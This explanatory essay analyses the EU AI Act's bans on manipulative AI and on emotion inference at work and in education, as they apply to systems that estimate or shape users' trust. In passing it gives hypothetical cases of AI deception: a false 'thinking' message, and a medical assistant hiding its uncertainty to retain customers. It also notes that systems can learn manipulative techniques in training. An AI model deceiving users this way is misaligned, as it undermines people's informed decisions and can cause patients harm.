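The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The technique must have the aim or effect of seriously impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must also cause her or others significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

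The harm condition excludes most of the cases here. Akbulut and colleagues contrast it with their own approach, which counts manipulation as harmful even when nothing bad follows. A false "thinking" message before a science question would almost certainly be legal under this article. A medical assistant that concealed its uncertainty to keep a customer might be illegal if patients were likely to be seriously hurt. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it doesn't list high trust as a vulnerability.

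The word "purposefully" raises the question of whose purpose counts. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written before the final text, argued that a system can have intent in the relevant sense without reasoning like a human, if its behavior is systematically aimed at an outcome. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission similarly accepted that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its maker intending it. A company therefore couldn't defend itself just by pointing out that nobody had programmed the behavior.

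The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The guidelines limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behavior such as facial expressions, posture or way of typing. The ban doesn't cover analyzing the content of what someone writes. It therefore doesn't apply to an assistant that estimates trust from ratings, accepted advice or the wording of messages.

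Estimates based on brain activity, sweating or movement are riskier, and their status depends on whether trust counts as an emotion. The Act's examples of emotions include happiness, anger and satisfaction but not trust, though the list isn't exhaustive. Researchers mostly define trust as an attitude, which suggests the ban doesn't apply. But a classifier trained on body signals may really be detecting fear or surprise, which would make the ban more likely to apply, whatever its designers call the output.

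A factory that wanted to adjust a robot arm to its workers' movements, as Campagna and colleagues propose, could try to rely on the safety exception. Under the guidelines, that exception covers only the protection of life and health. Slowing the arm because a worker near a hazardous chemical seems alarmed might qualify, but using the same signals to make workers accept a faster arm would not.
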